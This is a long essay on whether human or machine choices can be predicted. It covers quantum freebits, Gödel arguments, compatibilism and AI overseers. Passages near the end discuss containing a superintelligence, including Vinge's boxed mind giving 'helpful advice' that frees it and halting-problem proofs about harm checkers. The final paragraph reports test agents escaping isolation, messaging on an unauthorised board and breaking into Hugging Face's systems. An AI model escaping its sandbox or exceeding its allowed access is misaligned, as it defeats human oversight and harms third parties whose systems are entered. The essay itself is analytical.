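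In 2019, researchers used eight p-bits to factor numbers up to 945. The technology was still at an early stage in 2025. Normal Computing, an American company, announced in August that it had finished designing a "thermodynamic" chip and sent it for manufacture. Another American company, Extropic, presented a prototype in October and planned a chip with hundreds of thousands of p-bits for 2026. Extropic projected that its approach could match a GPU on a simple image-generating task with about one ten-thousandth of the energy, but it had not measured this on a finished product. Both companies want to save energy, not to give machines free will. Extropic also released software that simulates its chips on ordinary GPUs with pseudo-random numbers, so users can get the same kind of samples from a deterministic machine.

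Dyson (2015), a historian of science, argues more broadly in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* that no single deterministic machine will ever think as people do, because creative thinking requires machines that can make mistakes, abandon logic and learn. He expects machines that really think to be analogue, working with continuously varying quantities instead of separate digits. However, he allows that such a machine could run on digital parts, and he makes an exception for "non-deterministic networks of deterministic machines". The servers that run language models may already seem like such networks to their users, since an answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests.

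Dyson's reasons don't show that thinking needs non-determinism, because deterministic machines also make mistakes and learn. The image-recognition networks described earlier do both when their random seeds and arithmetic are fixed.

Analogue hardware could make a machine harder to predict in a way that a quantum generator does not. If a digital model gets random numbers from a quantum source, an engineer can still copy everything except those numbers and calculate the probability of every possible next token. An analogue machine stores its state as voltages or charges that nobody can measure exactly. If its behaviour is chaotic, no copy will stay accurate for long, even if the machine has no random element. Brains are hard to predict partly for the same reason.

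## Does human choice rest on something a computer cannot have?

Better instruments might one day let scientists copy a brain as exactly as engineers copy a program. Some physicists, biologists and philosophers think this will never happen, because human choice depends on something that no digital computer has. Their candidates include quantum states that nobody can copy, thoughts that no program could produce, consciousness, and the way living things maintain themselves.

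Turing held a view of this kind when he was 19. Aaronson quotes a 1932 letter from Turing to the mother of Christopher Morcom, a school friend who had died. Turing wrote that nobody can know the exact state of atoms and electrons, so the idea that everything is predestined breaks down. He thought people have a will "able to determine the action of the atoms" in some part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the result. By 1951 he was defending machine intelligence, but he still mentioned in a radio talk that year the physicist Arthur Eddington's view that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to predict a brain by calculation, even in theory.

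### A brain that nobody can copy

Aaronson asks whether any device that obeys the laws of physics could copy everything in a person's brain that matters for behaviour, without harming the person, and then give reliable probabilities for what they will do. If none could, the person has what he calls Knightian freedom, because nobody could give even the kind of probabilities for their behaviour that physicists give for radioactive decay.

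The answer depends on whether brains have something like the digital abstraction that engineers build into computers, and nobody knows whether they do. If they do, a brain would store everything relevant to memory and thought in features large enough to measure safely, such as the strengths of its synapses. Smaller events would be only noise with known probabilities, and a copy of the brain that left them out would still be good enough.

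If the smaller events do matter, the no-cloning theorem from quantum mechanics might make copying impossible. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, a measurement gives 0 with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The measurement also destroys the combination, so it reveals only one bit.

Suppose a copying machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn a combination of 0 and 1 into the same combination of 00 and 11. Given 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩, it produces 0.6|00⟩ + 0.8|11⟩, and measurements of the two qubits always agree. Two real copies would be independent and would disagree about 46% of the time (2 × 0.36 × 0.64). So the machine has not made a copy, and no other machine could copy every possible qubit.

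The theorem alone doesn't make anything unpredictable in the Knightian sense, because someone who knows how a qubit was prepared can prepare another or calculate the probabilities. Aaronson therefore supposes that the world contains "freebits", qubits for which even the most complete physical description would not provide reliable probabilities. Photons with a slowly drifting bias are not freebits if they come from a faulty laser in the next room, because a physicist could have discovered the bias by measuring the laser. A freebit's history must lead back to the early universe without passing through anything a predictor could have measured in this way.

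Photons from the cosmic microwave background are a possible source. Many have travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and they constantly reach the Earth. But Aaronson sees two problems. The hot gas that emitted the photons might itself count as something measurable, and a person deep in a mine would be shielded from them and so would presumably lose their freedom while there.

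### How a freebit could affect a decision

The brain would have to amplify the freebit. In Aaronson's example, an electron in the brain absorbs a photon, which slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near an ion channel. The channel opens, its neuron fires, and other neurons fire in turn. This has to happen fairly quickly. He thinks ten seconds between the amplification and the firing would be acceptable, but a year would not. The photon must also have no other large effects, because a predictor could measure those and infer what the photon would do to the brain.

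Aaronson argues that the weather lacks Knightian freedom, even though chaos amplifies small events in the atmosphere too, because forecasters can give good probabilities for it. Suppose a supercomputer gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. One more butterfly might determine whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, which already averages over the effects of millions of other butterflies. In a brain, one event that pushes a neuron over its threshold might change the probability of a decision, and a very bad decision could affect the rest of the person's life. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it. Ordinary heat noise also pushes neurons over their thresholds, and a freebit's influence may be lost among these events, just as the butterfly's is.

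The objection Aaronson considers most serious involves a deterministic program that converses as well as a person and breaks ties using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil has Knightian freedom, the program seems to have it too, and to lose it when someone unplugs the box. Yet the gerbil knows nothing about the conversation and contributes nothing to the program's intelligence. The board-game program that took its numbers from a fly is a simple version of this setup.

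Aaronson replies that an engineer can replace the gerbil with another source of numbers without changing the program. It may be impossible to separate a brain's noise from its thinking as cleanly, because a scan fine enough to record everything relevant might disturb the quantum states it was meant to record. But if everything relevant to thought is much larger than the scale at which quantum effects matter, the scan would work and the brain would be like the program with the gerbil. Aaronson leaves this question to neuroscience.

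Several discoveries would refute the freebit picture. Scientists might learn to predict people as accurately as they predict comets, or at least to give accurate probabilities for everything people do. They might find that quantum events take far too long to affect decisions, or that a predictor could trace every relevant quantum state to a measurable cause. An observation that would confirm the picture is harder to imagine. Even if an experiment showed that a single photon could change a choice within seconds, the photon might still have ordinary probabilities. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the idea himself.

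He sees no reason why a computer could not pass the Turing test, so the success of AI systems is not evidence against his view either. He suggests that a digital imitation of a particular person might fool that person's closest friends for decades. But the imitation and the person might still make different choices, so the imitation would not be a reliable way to predict what the person will do.

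### Exact predictions and noisy quantum computers

A more modest argument relies only on well-established physics. Wiseman and Eisert (2007), in *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, point out that anyone can predict a digital computer by giving the same input to an identical machine. A brain, however, is an analogue system and probably chaotic. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly, and chaos amplifies the remaining uncertainty. They cite an estimate that this would make even the orientation of Saturn's moon Hyperion, which tumbles chaotically, completely unpredictable within 20 years, and they expect a brain to become unpredictable much sooner.

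Wiseman and Eisert conclude that an artificial intelligence on a digital computer would be predictable in a way that people are not, though it could still have empathy and write poetry. They illustrate the difference with Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both. Wiseman and Eisert argue that an AI that believed it had free will would try to outwit the predictor and choose wrongly. In their view, no such predictor could exist for a human player.

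Their argument supports a real difference between people and computers, but engineers could easily remove that difference by giving the computer a quantum source of random numbers. Exact prediction is also a demanding standard, since a person can be very predictable even if no one knows every detail of their future. An accurate long-range forecast of everything a person did would refute the claim about brains, but the good short-range forecasts that already exist do not.

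This kind of unpredictability is possible even if the brain is deterministic. Wiseman favours David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions and move deterministically. Nobody else could learn the exact positions of the particles in someone's brain, because a measurement that precise would destroy the brain. The person's choices would therefore be unpredictable to everyone else, even though their own physical state determined them.

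The mathematician Kalai (2022), in *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will*, argues that some systems can't be reliably predicted even as a set of probabilities. A quantum computer calculates with qubits and produces strings of 0s and 1s with certain probabilities. Unwanted interactions with its surroundings, called noise, disturb the calculation. Most experts think engineers can reduce this noise until error-correcting codes remove what is left. Kalai thinks the noise will always remain too high for that, and that the output is too sensitive to the details of the noise for anyone to reliably give its probabilities. He claims this is true of Google's Sycamore processor even when it uses only 12 qubits. He argues that the quantum processes in a brain are probably more complicated, so even the probabilities of a chess player's next move should be harder to predict.

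Kalai admits that one step in his argument is weak. His mathematics describes what happens when the number of qubits grows while the noise stays fixed, and he infers from this how far engineers can reduce the noise. This inference is not standard, and he says it conflicts with the strong intuition of experts. In December 2024, Google reported that the error rate on a newer processor fell by about half each time the company enlarged the error-correcting code. This counts against Kalai, because errors should fall this way once the noise is below the level he considers unreachable. His argument also assumes that complicated quantum processes affect human decisions, which nobody has shown.

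Even if Kalai were right about noise, a machine could have the same deep unpredictability that he attributes to people. A computer would have it if it were connected to a noisy quantum processor such as Sycamore.

### Thoughts that no program could produce

Other writers argue that human thought is not computable, which means that no program could reproduce it even with unlimited time and memory. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In outline:

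1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning follows a program M, which never affirms a false statement.
2. Anyone who has M's code can construct a mathematical statement S that amounts to "M will never affirm this statement".
3. If M affirmed S, then S would be false, and M would have affirmed a false statement. So M never affirms S, and S is true.
4. The mathematician can see that S is true, but M can never affirm it. The mathematician's reasoning therefore does not follow M after all.

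The usual reply is that the mathematician doesn't know that S is true. The first three steps show only that S is true if M never makes a mistake, and M can prove that too. To conclude that S is true, the mathematician would have to know that M never errs, and people are not good at judging this. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, thought his system was sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that imitated them perfectly would make mistakes too, contrary to step 1.

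The same argument applies to people. Penrose can't affirm "Penrose will never affirm this statement" without contradicting himself, but anyone else can, including a computer. Aaronson thinks the argument does establish something weaker, that someone who knows an AI's code can show that it is following a program. But it is easier to show this by running the code and checking that it gives the same answers as the AI.

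Penrose also needs a physical process that no computer could simulate. Wiseman and Eisert point out that ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, because a quantum computer can compute only what an ordinary computer can, though it is sometimes much faster. Penrose therefore suggests that a future theory combining quantum mechanics with gravity will describe the process. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposes that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

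Their proposal requires the microtubules to stay in quantum combinations long enough to affect thought. In a warm, wet brain, the surrounding molecules constantly disturb these combinations and break them down. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a combination of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues replied that Tegmark had used the wrong model, and estimated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds for microtubules. Even this is shorter than a single nerve spike, which lasts about a thousandth of a second. Tegmark's calculation is a much weaker objection to Aaronson's picture, which requires the brain to amplify one tiny quantum event but not to keep large parts of itself in a quantum combination.

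Penrose predicts that gravity makes quantum superpositions of sufficiently heavy objects collapse, which physicists could test in the laboratory. Failing to find the collapse where he predicts it would count against his theory. Finding it wouldn't prove that the collapse follows a rule no computer can simulate, or that brains make use of it. Language models reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but this can't settle the matter, because Penrose argues that every program has limits, however good it is at mathematics.

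### Not computable does not mean unpredictable

If human thought were uncomputable, it would not follow that people are hard to predict. All four combinations are possible:

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | An adding machine | A secure pseudo-random number generator with a secret seed |
| Not computable | An endless list that is almost all 0s | An endless series of quantum coin tosses |

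The list in the bottom left corner has 0 in every position except possibly the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and so on. The 10th position is 1 if the first of all possible programs eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, the 100th position depends in the same way on the second program, and so on. No program can produce the whole list, because such a program would solve the halting problem. But someone who always guesses 0 will be wrong at most six times in the first million positions.

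The coin tosses are almost certain to be uncomputable as well, because there are vastly more endless series than there are programs. A computer with a quantum source therefore already produces uncomputable output, though this doesn't help it solve problems that other computers can't. Any finite record of someone's choices is computable, because a program can contain the list and print it, so watching people choose could never prove that their choices are uncomputable.

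Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, identify free will with uncomputability. They describe a person influenced by natural desires and by a rational understanding of what would be best. A number α between 0 and 1 represents the strength of the person's free will. If the person desires evil but understands that good would be best, they choose good with probability α. A saint has an α of 1 and always chooses good, so the saint is both predictable and free. A "conscientious criminal" with an α of 0.5 knows what is right but does it only half the time, so random behaviour in this model is a sign of weak free will.

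Nayakar and Srikanth argue that α is in general uncomputable and comes from something outside physics, because an agent can defy a prediction about itself. But the agent in their proof is a program, and even the machine with two lamps could do the same, so the argument gives no reason to think that people have an ability machines lack. They also acknowledge that free will in their sense is not scientifically falsifiable. They think people can only experience it for themselves, so no observation could count decisively for or against their theory.

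### Consciousness as the source of choice

In *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2022), Federico Faggin, who led the design of Intel's first microprocessor, and the quantum physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano propose that a conscious experience is a quantum state as the system itself knows it "from inside". They compare the privacy of experiences with that of quantum states. Nobody can fully convey what chocolate tastes like to them, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or read out everything in it.

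An outside observer can calculate only the probabilities of what such a system will do next. D'Ariano and Faggin interpret the outcome that occurs as the system's free choice. On this view, a program on an ordinary computer has no private experience and cannot choose freely, because its bits are easy to copy.

Experiences and quantum states are both private, but this is an analogy, not evidence that experiences are quantum states. Measuring the outcomes can't support the theory either, because free choices would follow the same quantum probabilities as blind chance. Nayakar and Srikanth raise a related difficulty. If physics gives someone a 70% chance of choosing the fish, then over 10,000 independent choices they will almost certainly choose it between 6,800 and 7,200 times. Someone whose choices have to keep to a fixed average does not seem to control them.

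D'Ariano and Faggin do not predict that people's choices depart from the quantum probabilities, though such a departure would be remarkable evidence that something beyond known physics was involved. Their theory seems to need the brain to maintain large quantum states, and Tegmark's estimate counts against that. The theory also allows experience in quantum systems generally, so it gives no reason why a suitable quantum computer should not have experiences and make free choices.

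### Living things and their own purposes

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that the difference lies in being alive. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself to survive, so things in its surroundings can be good or bad for it. It can also discover new uses for them. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Nobody could list all its possible uses in advance, because new ones arise with new situations and purposes. Roli and colleagues argue that a program works within possibilities its programmers have defined, so it can't discover new uses as an organism does.

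Language models can at least suggest unusual uses for objects, as they did in Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests. Roli and colleagues could reply that the models learned from texts in which people describe such uses, and that naming a use is different from needing one. A better test would give a robot a practical problem and unfamiliar objects, with nothing similar in its training data. The argument would be much weaker if robots regularly improvised solutions as well as crows or children do, and stronger if they kept failing as they improved at everything else.

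The step from "nobody can list every use" to "no program can find a new one" is also doubtful. A crow can bend a wire into a hook without listing every use of wire, and a machine wouldn't need such a list either. A network that learns can form categories its programmers never wrote down.

In *Free Agents* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that physics does not fix in advance everything that happens in a brain. He thinks this leaves room for the organism as a whole to decide what it does, based on goals and meanings that evolution and experience have built into its nervous system. In his account, noise provides options and flexibility, and the organism uses or suppresses it as needed. The behavior of the rats that varied their choices more against a stronger opponent fits this account. Showing that a brain's earlier state fully determines what it does next would count against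 it, since Mitchell thinks determinism would leave no room for choice.

Mitchell does not think agency requires living tissue. An artificial agent might have it if it had its own reasons to act and had to deal with the consequences. A chatbot that waits for a prompt doesn't meet this standard. An agent built on a language model comes closer, since it can pursue a goal through many steps and save notes about what it has learned. But a user normally supplies the goal, and the agent may face no consequences if it fails. Engineers could test how much this matters by building machines that have to find their own energy and protect themselves from damage, then checking whether they choose differently.

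In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that no machine will ever match human intelligence, and in particular that none will master open-ended conversation. They say that computers can run only mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system such as a brain. Such a system keeps changing how it works, so past data doesn't represent its future behaviour.

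The evidence on conversation is mixed. In the Turing tests described earlier, models often passed for human in short typed chats but rarely when there was no time limit. It would support Landgrebe and Smith if machines kept failing long tests as they improved at short ones. If machines passed for human in conversations lasting weeks, it would be hard to argue that they had not mastered dialogue.

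The premise could be true even if the conclusion is false, because a program does not need an accurate model of any particular brain to hold a conversation. Two people can talk without understanding each other's neurons. The premise is a better reason to doubt that anyone will perfectly forecast one person's life.

### Choice without a special ingredient

Compatibilists think that a determined choice can still be free, so they consider this search for a special ingredient a mistake. The computer scientist John McCarthy applied this view to robots, asking which kinds of free will would make them more useful. McCarthy (2000) observed that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics or chaos.

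McCarthy's account depends on what it means for a deterministic machine to be able to do something that it will not do. One of his examples has three connected machines. Machine 2 keeps a running total that starts at 0, and at each step it adds the output of machine 1 and twice the output of machine 3. Machine 1's rule makes it send 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, while machine 3 always sends 0. The total is 2 after the first step and never goes down, so it will never be 1.

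To find out what machine 1 can do, McCarthy imagines replacing its output with any signals he likes. If the first signal were 1, the total would become 1, so machine 1 can make the total 1, but it won't. Machine 3 can't make the total 1, because it can only add to the 2 that machine 1 has already sent. Although the rules determine everything that happens, there is still a definite difference between what a machine can't do and what it can do but won't.

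McCarthy thought a robot that chooses by reasoning should use this sense of "can". Before it has finished reasoning, it doesn't know what it will do, so it should treat every result its actions could achieve as possible. He also thought free will comes in degrees. A car has none, while a chess program has a little because it lists the legal moves, scores them and plays the best. A human player can also think about the whole set of choices, and may avoid a cramped position because it leaves too few good moves. A robot that could do this might deliberately keep its options open.

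McCarthy's later paper, *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), separated choosing into two stages. The machine first works out its possible actions and their consequences, then takes the action it prefers. McCarthy suggested that people feel they have free will because they can observe the stage at which several options are available. Neither stage requires a random draw.

*A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) defines free will as the ability to replace a predictable choice with a random one. Its agent first chooses according to the weather, driving if it is raining, cycling if the sky is grey and walking if the weather is nice. A switch may then make it choose again at random from driving, cycling, walking and staying at home. A few lines of code would give a computer this ability, but the luck objection, that a random choice is not under the agent's control, applies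 in full.

Philosophers have recently applied the compatibilist approach to language models. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should ask whether the best explanation of what a system does treats it as an agent with goals, alternatives to choose from and control over its actions, rather than look for indeterministic algorithms or unpredictable behaviour. On his account, a system may be deterministic at the level of its electronics and still have alternatives at the level of its goals and choices, just as a person might have alternatives when making decisions even if their atoms behave deterministically. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, notes that his conditions don't require consciousness. Anyone who thinks a choice is free only if it is consciously experienced will therefore reject his account.

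The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela used ideas from List and Daniel Dennett to assess two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and an imaginary military drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he concluded that such agents pursue goals, make genuine choices and control their actions, and so have free will in a functional sense. This means only that talking about goals and choices is the best way to explain what the agents do. It does not require them to be conscious or to have been able to act differently in exactly the same physical state. Because the drone is imaginary, it provides no evidence about how a real one behaves.

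No brain scan or physics experiment could refute compatibilism, because it is a view about what counts as a free choice. Observations can still show whether a particular machine meets a compatibilist's conditions. If an agent finds another route to its goal when one is blocked, and changes its plan when it learns something new, people have a reason to explain its behavior in terms of goals. That explanation becomes weaker if a trivial change in the wording of its instructions makes the agent abandon the goal. Someone who knows an agent's goals should be able to predict much of what it does, so on this account an agent that chooses well may be easier to predict.

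## Can anyone predict a machine that is more capable than its overseers?

Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict what it will do. A beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win but can't predict the grandmaster's next move. The beginner can see the whole board and knows every rule, but lacks the skill to work out which move is best.

A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position is just as hard for a beginner to predict, so the difficulty doesn't come from chance.

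### Wiener's checkers player and Vinge's wall

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which is close to what Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine. His main evidence was programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program scored each possible move on quantities such as the pieces gained and their mobility, and played the highest-scoring move. From time to time it stopped playing, analyzed its past games and adjusted the weight of each quantity to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer with tactics that Wiener said "may be quite unforeseen".

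Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late. For example, a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

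Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took the idea further in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought science fiction writers had been the first to notice the problem. When they tried to describe a future with minds greater than their own, they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge doubts that people could keep a mind more capable than their own locked up and safely use its advice. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

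This prisoner is only faster than the masters, who could follow the prisoner's reasoning if they had time. That is an extreme form of Wiener's problem. Vinge thought a mind might also be better in a way that speed can't make up for. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would reach any human insight.

### Two kinds of surprise

*Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) shows that a weaker player can say more about a stronger player's moves than about the moves of a player who rolls dice, even though both are unpredictable. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, describes himself as a very weak chess player. Suppose someone shows him a position and asks what Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would play. He can't be sure, but he can give odds, say 60% for one move, 30% for another and 10% for a third. Now suppose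 a computer picks its moves at random with exactly those odds.

On every turn, Yudkowsky makes the same prediction for the computer as for Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer plays a move he gave a 10% chance, it is probably a blunder picked at random, but if Kasparov plays it, he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed. Yudkowsky concludes that the "creative unpredictability of intelligence" is different from the noisy kind, because the result remains predictable when the moves are not.

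In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a belief in someone's greater skill can be meaningful even if it doesn't help predict their moves. He can't tell Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G, so he would make the same predictions about both players' moves. But because he believes Kasparov is more skilled, he predicts that Kasparov will win when the two play each other.

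Chess ratings make such predictions precise. In the standard Elo system, if one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has 0.99. Someone who knows only the two ratings can therefore be nearly certain of the result. Predicting the moves is much harder. Even an expert with a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves would have about one chance in a trillion of guessing 40 in a row.

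But a surprising move is a sign of skill only if the observer already knows that the player is good. One reader pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky that a player who moves at random is also surprising, but in that case the surprise is a sign that the player will lose.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have considered playing, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. A part of AlphaGo trained on human games estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move.

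Its developers had not foreseen the move either. Yampolskiy (2019) makes the same point in *Unpredictability of AI* about IBM's Deep Blue and about AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. Their developers did not know which move would come next and could predict only that the program would try to win.

AlphaGo's match against Lee also shows how much predicting the result depends on knowing who is stronger. Lee had expected to win comfortably, but he lost four games to one. He won his one game after a move that AlphaGo had given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and to which it replied badly. So the stronger player usually wins, but a weaker one can sometimes surprise it.

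### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that a person could accurately predict all of its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Someone who can make the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is.
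5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict all of its decisions.

Yudkowsky reasons the same way about chess. If he could predict exactly where a stronger opponent would move, he could play those moves himself and would be at least as good a player.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. A beginner who consults a chess program can play all of its moves and still be a beginner. Likewise, an engineer who runs a copy of the superintelligence in advance can learn its decisions without becoming any smarter. So the proof can apply only to people who predict by their own reasoning alone.

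But running a copy has drawbacks. It needs the same inputs as the original, which may not be available in advance. A copy that can act on the world is as dangerous as the original, so its owners would have to run it somewhere isolated and guess at what the original will encounter. Even a correct prediction may not help someone much if they don't understand it. A beginner who learns that the program will give up its queen still can't tell whether that is a brilliant sacrifice or a mistake.

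The proof also concerns predicting every decision, but many individual decisions are easy to predict. Lloyd's wife knew what he would order for lunch without knowing the physics behind his choice, and a beginner can often see that a grandmaster will take back a captured piece.

The proof also doesn't apply to someone who predicts only what kind of result to expect. Yampolskiy acknowledges this, and accepts that statistical prediction can do better than random guessing. He also quotes several people who thought much about superintelligence would be predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that its makers would influence its values, and that those values would then largely determine what the world became. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought people could at least rule out anything the laws of physics forbid. Both predictions are about outcomes, and the accuracy of Bostrom's depends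 on how well people know the machine's values.

The case that matters most for safety is an overseer who doesn't care what the machine does as long as it does no harm. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. The novice can be sure of this without understanding the program's strategy, because the program has no arm.

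An overseer can therefore sometimes rule out harm without predicting a single action, but only if the overseer knows every way the machine could affect the world. Yudkowsky worries about a machine that can use options people haven't thought of and might not recognise if they saw them. The overseer would then have to exclude a whole class of actions without being able to list them. That is a serious difficulty, but Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that it can never be overcome, so his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible goes further than the proof. He adds that people can still aim for safer AI, because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

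### A proof about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, address the question of harm directly. They ask whether there could be a checker that examines any program, together with its input, and always correctly reports whether running it would harm people. They prove that there couldn't be, by way of the halting problem:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
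2. Take any program T. Build a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then, if T ever finishes, does something known to harm people.
3. The new program is harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs for ever.
4. By examining the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether T stops. It could do this for every T, which Turing proved impossible.

So far this result is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. No checker could then be right about it in every situation. They write that in practice people would have to accept a checker with some error rate, which might be very small but never zero.

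The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply the next month. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but points out that engineers only need to check the program they have built, not arbitrary programs. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

One of the original paper's examples now supports the reply. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard tiny programs can be to analyse with the "busy beaver", the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. The best five-state machine then known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody could prove that about 40 others would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that no five-state machine runs longer than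 that before stopping. It took decades to find arguments for particular machines, but the lack of a general method didn't prevent a proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers can prove things about particular programs through formal verification, which railways use for train scheduling. They thought it worked only for very restricted programs and would be useless for a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that such a machine would not have to run arbitrary programs, and that its designers could build it not to.

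Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) take a similar position in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard. But they argue that engineers could build a system from operations already proved to be aligned, and require it to stop after a finite number of steps. The design would then make the system safe, so nobody would have to test for safety afterwards.

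The reply is right about what is possible in principle, but it is less reassuring about the systems that companies actually build. Nobody has assembled a large language model from proven parts, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that no one chose individually. Calculating one token always takes a limited number of steps, so the halting problem doesn't arise there. But many companies let their agents write and run programs, which CSER said designers could avoid. A time limit ensures that those programs stop, but they could still do harm before then. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this "a great potential source of risk".

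### What developers can predict

Some things about large AI systems have turned out to be surprisingly predictable. The best known is a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, which falls smoothly as developers use more computing power in training. Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows, while c is the part of the loss that more computing can't remove. For example, if using 100 times the computing halves the first term, using 10,000 times the computing quarters it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the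 computing.

OpenAI also predicted the share of problems GPT-4 would solve in part of a programming test. Other skills were harder to forecast. One task asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction.

More recent work tries to predict success on individual questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question on 18 scales, including how much reasoning and specialist knowledge it requires. The researchers use a model's past results to estimate how well it handles each kind of demand, then predict whether it will get a new question right. Microsoft Research, which took part, reported that the predictions were correct about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and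 Llama 3.1 405B.

How good this result is depends on what it is compared with. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. The questions also came from existing tests, in which the model gives an answer and someone marks it.

Like a chess rating, these forecasts are about results. A developer may learn from them that a model will probably solve a problem, but not how. The method matters a great deal when an agent works on a task for days with tools that affect other computers, though it may hardly matter in a written exam.

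### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many of them got out of their isolated environments, exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed this and that most of the activity came from an internal research model.

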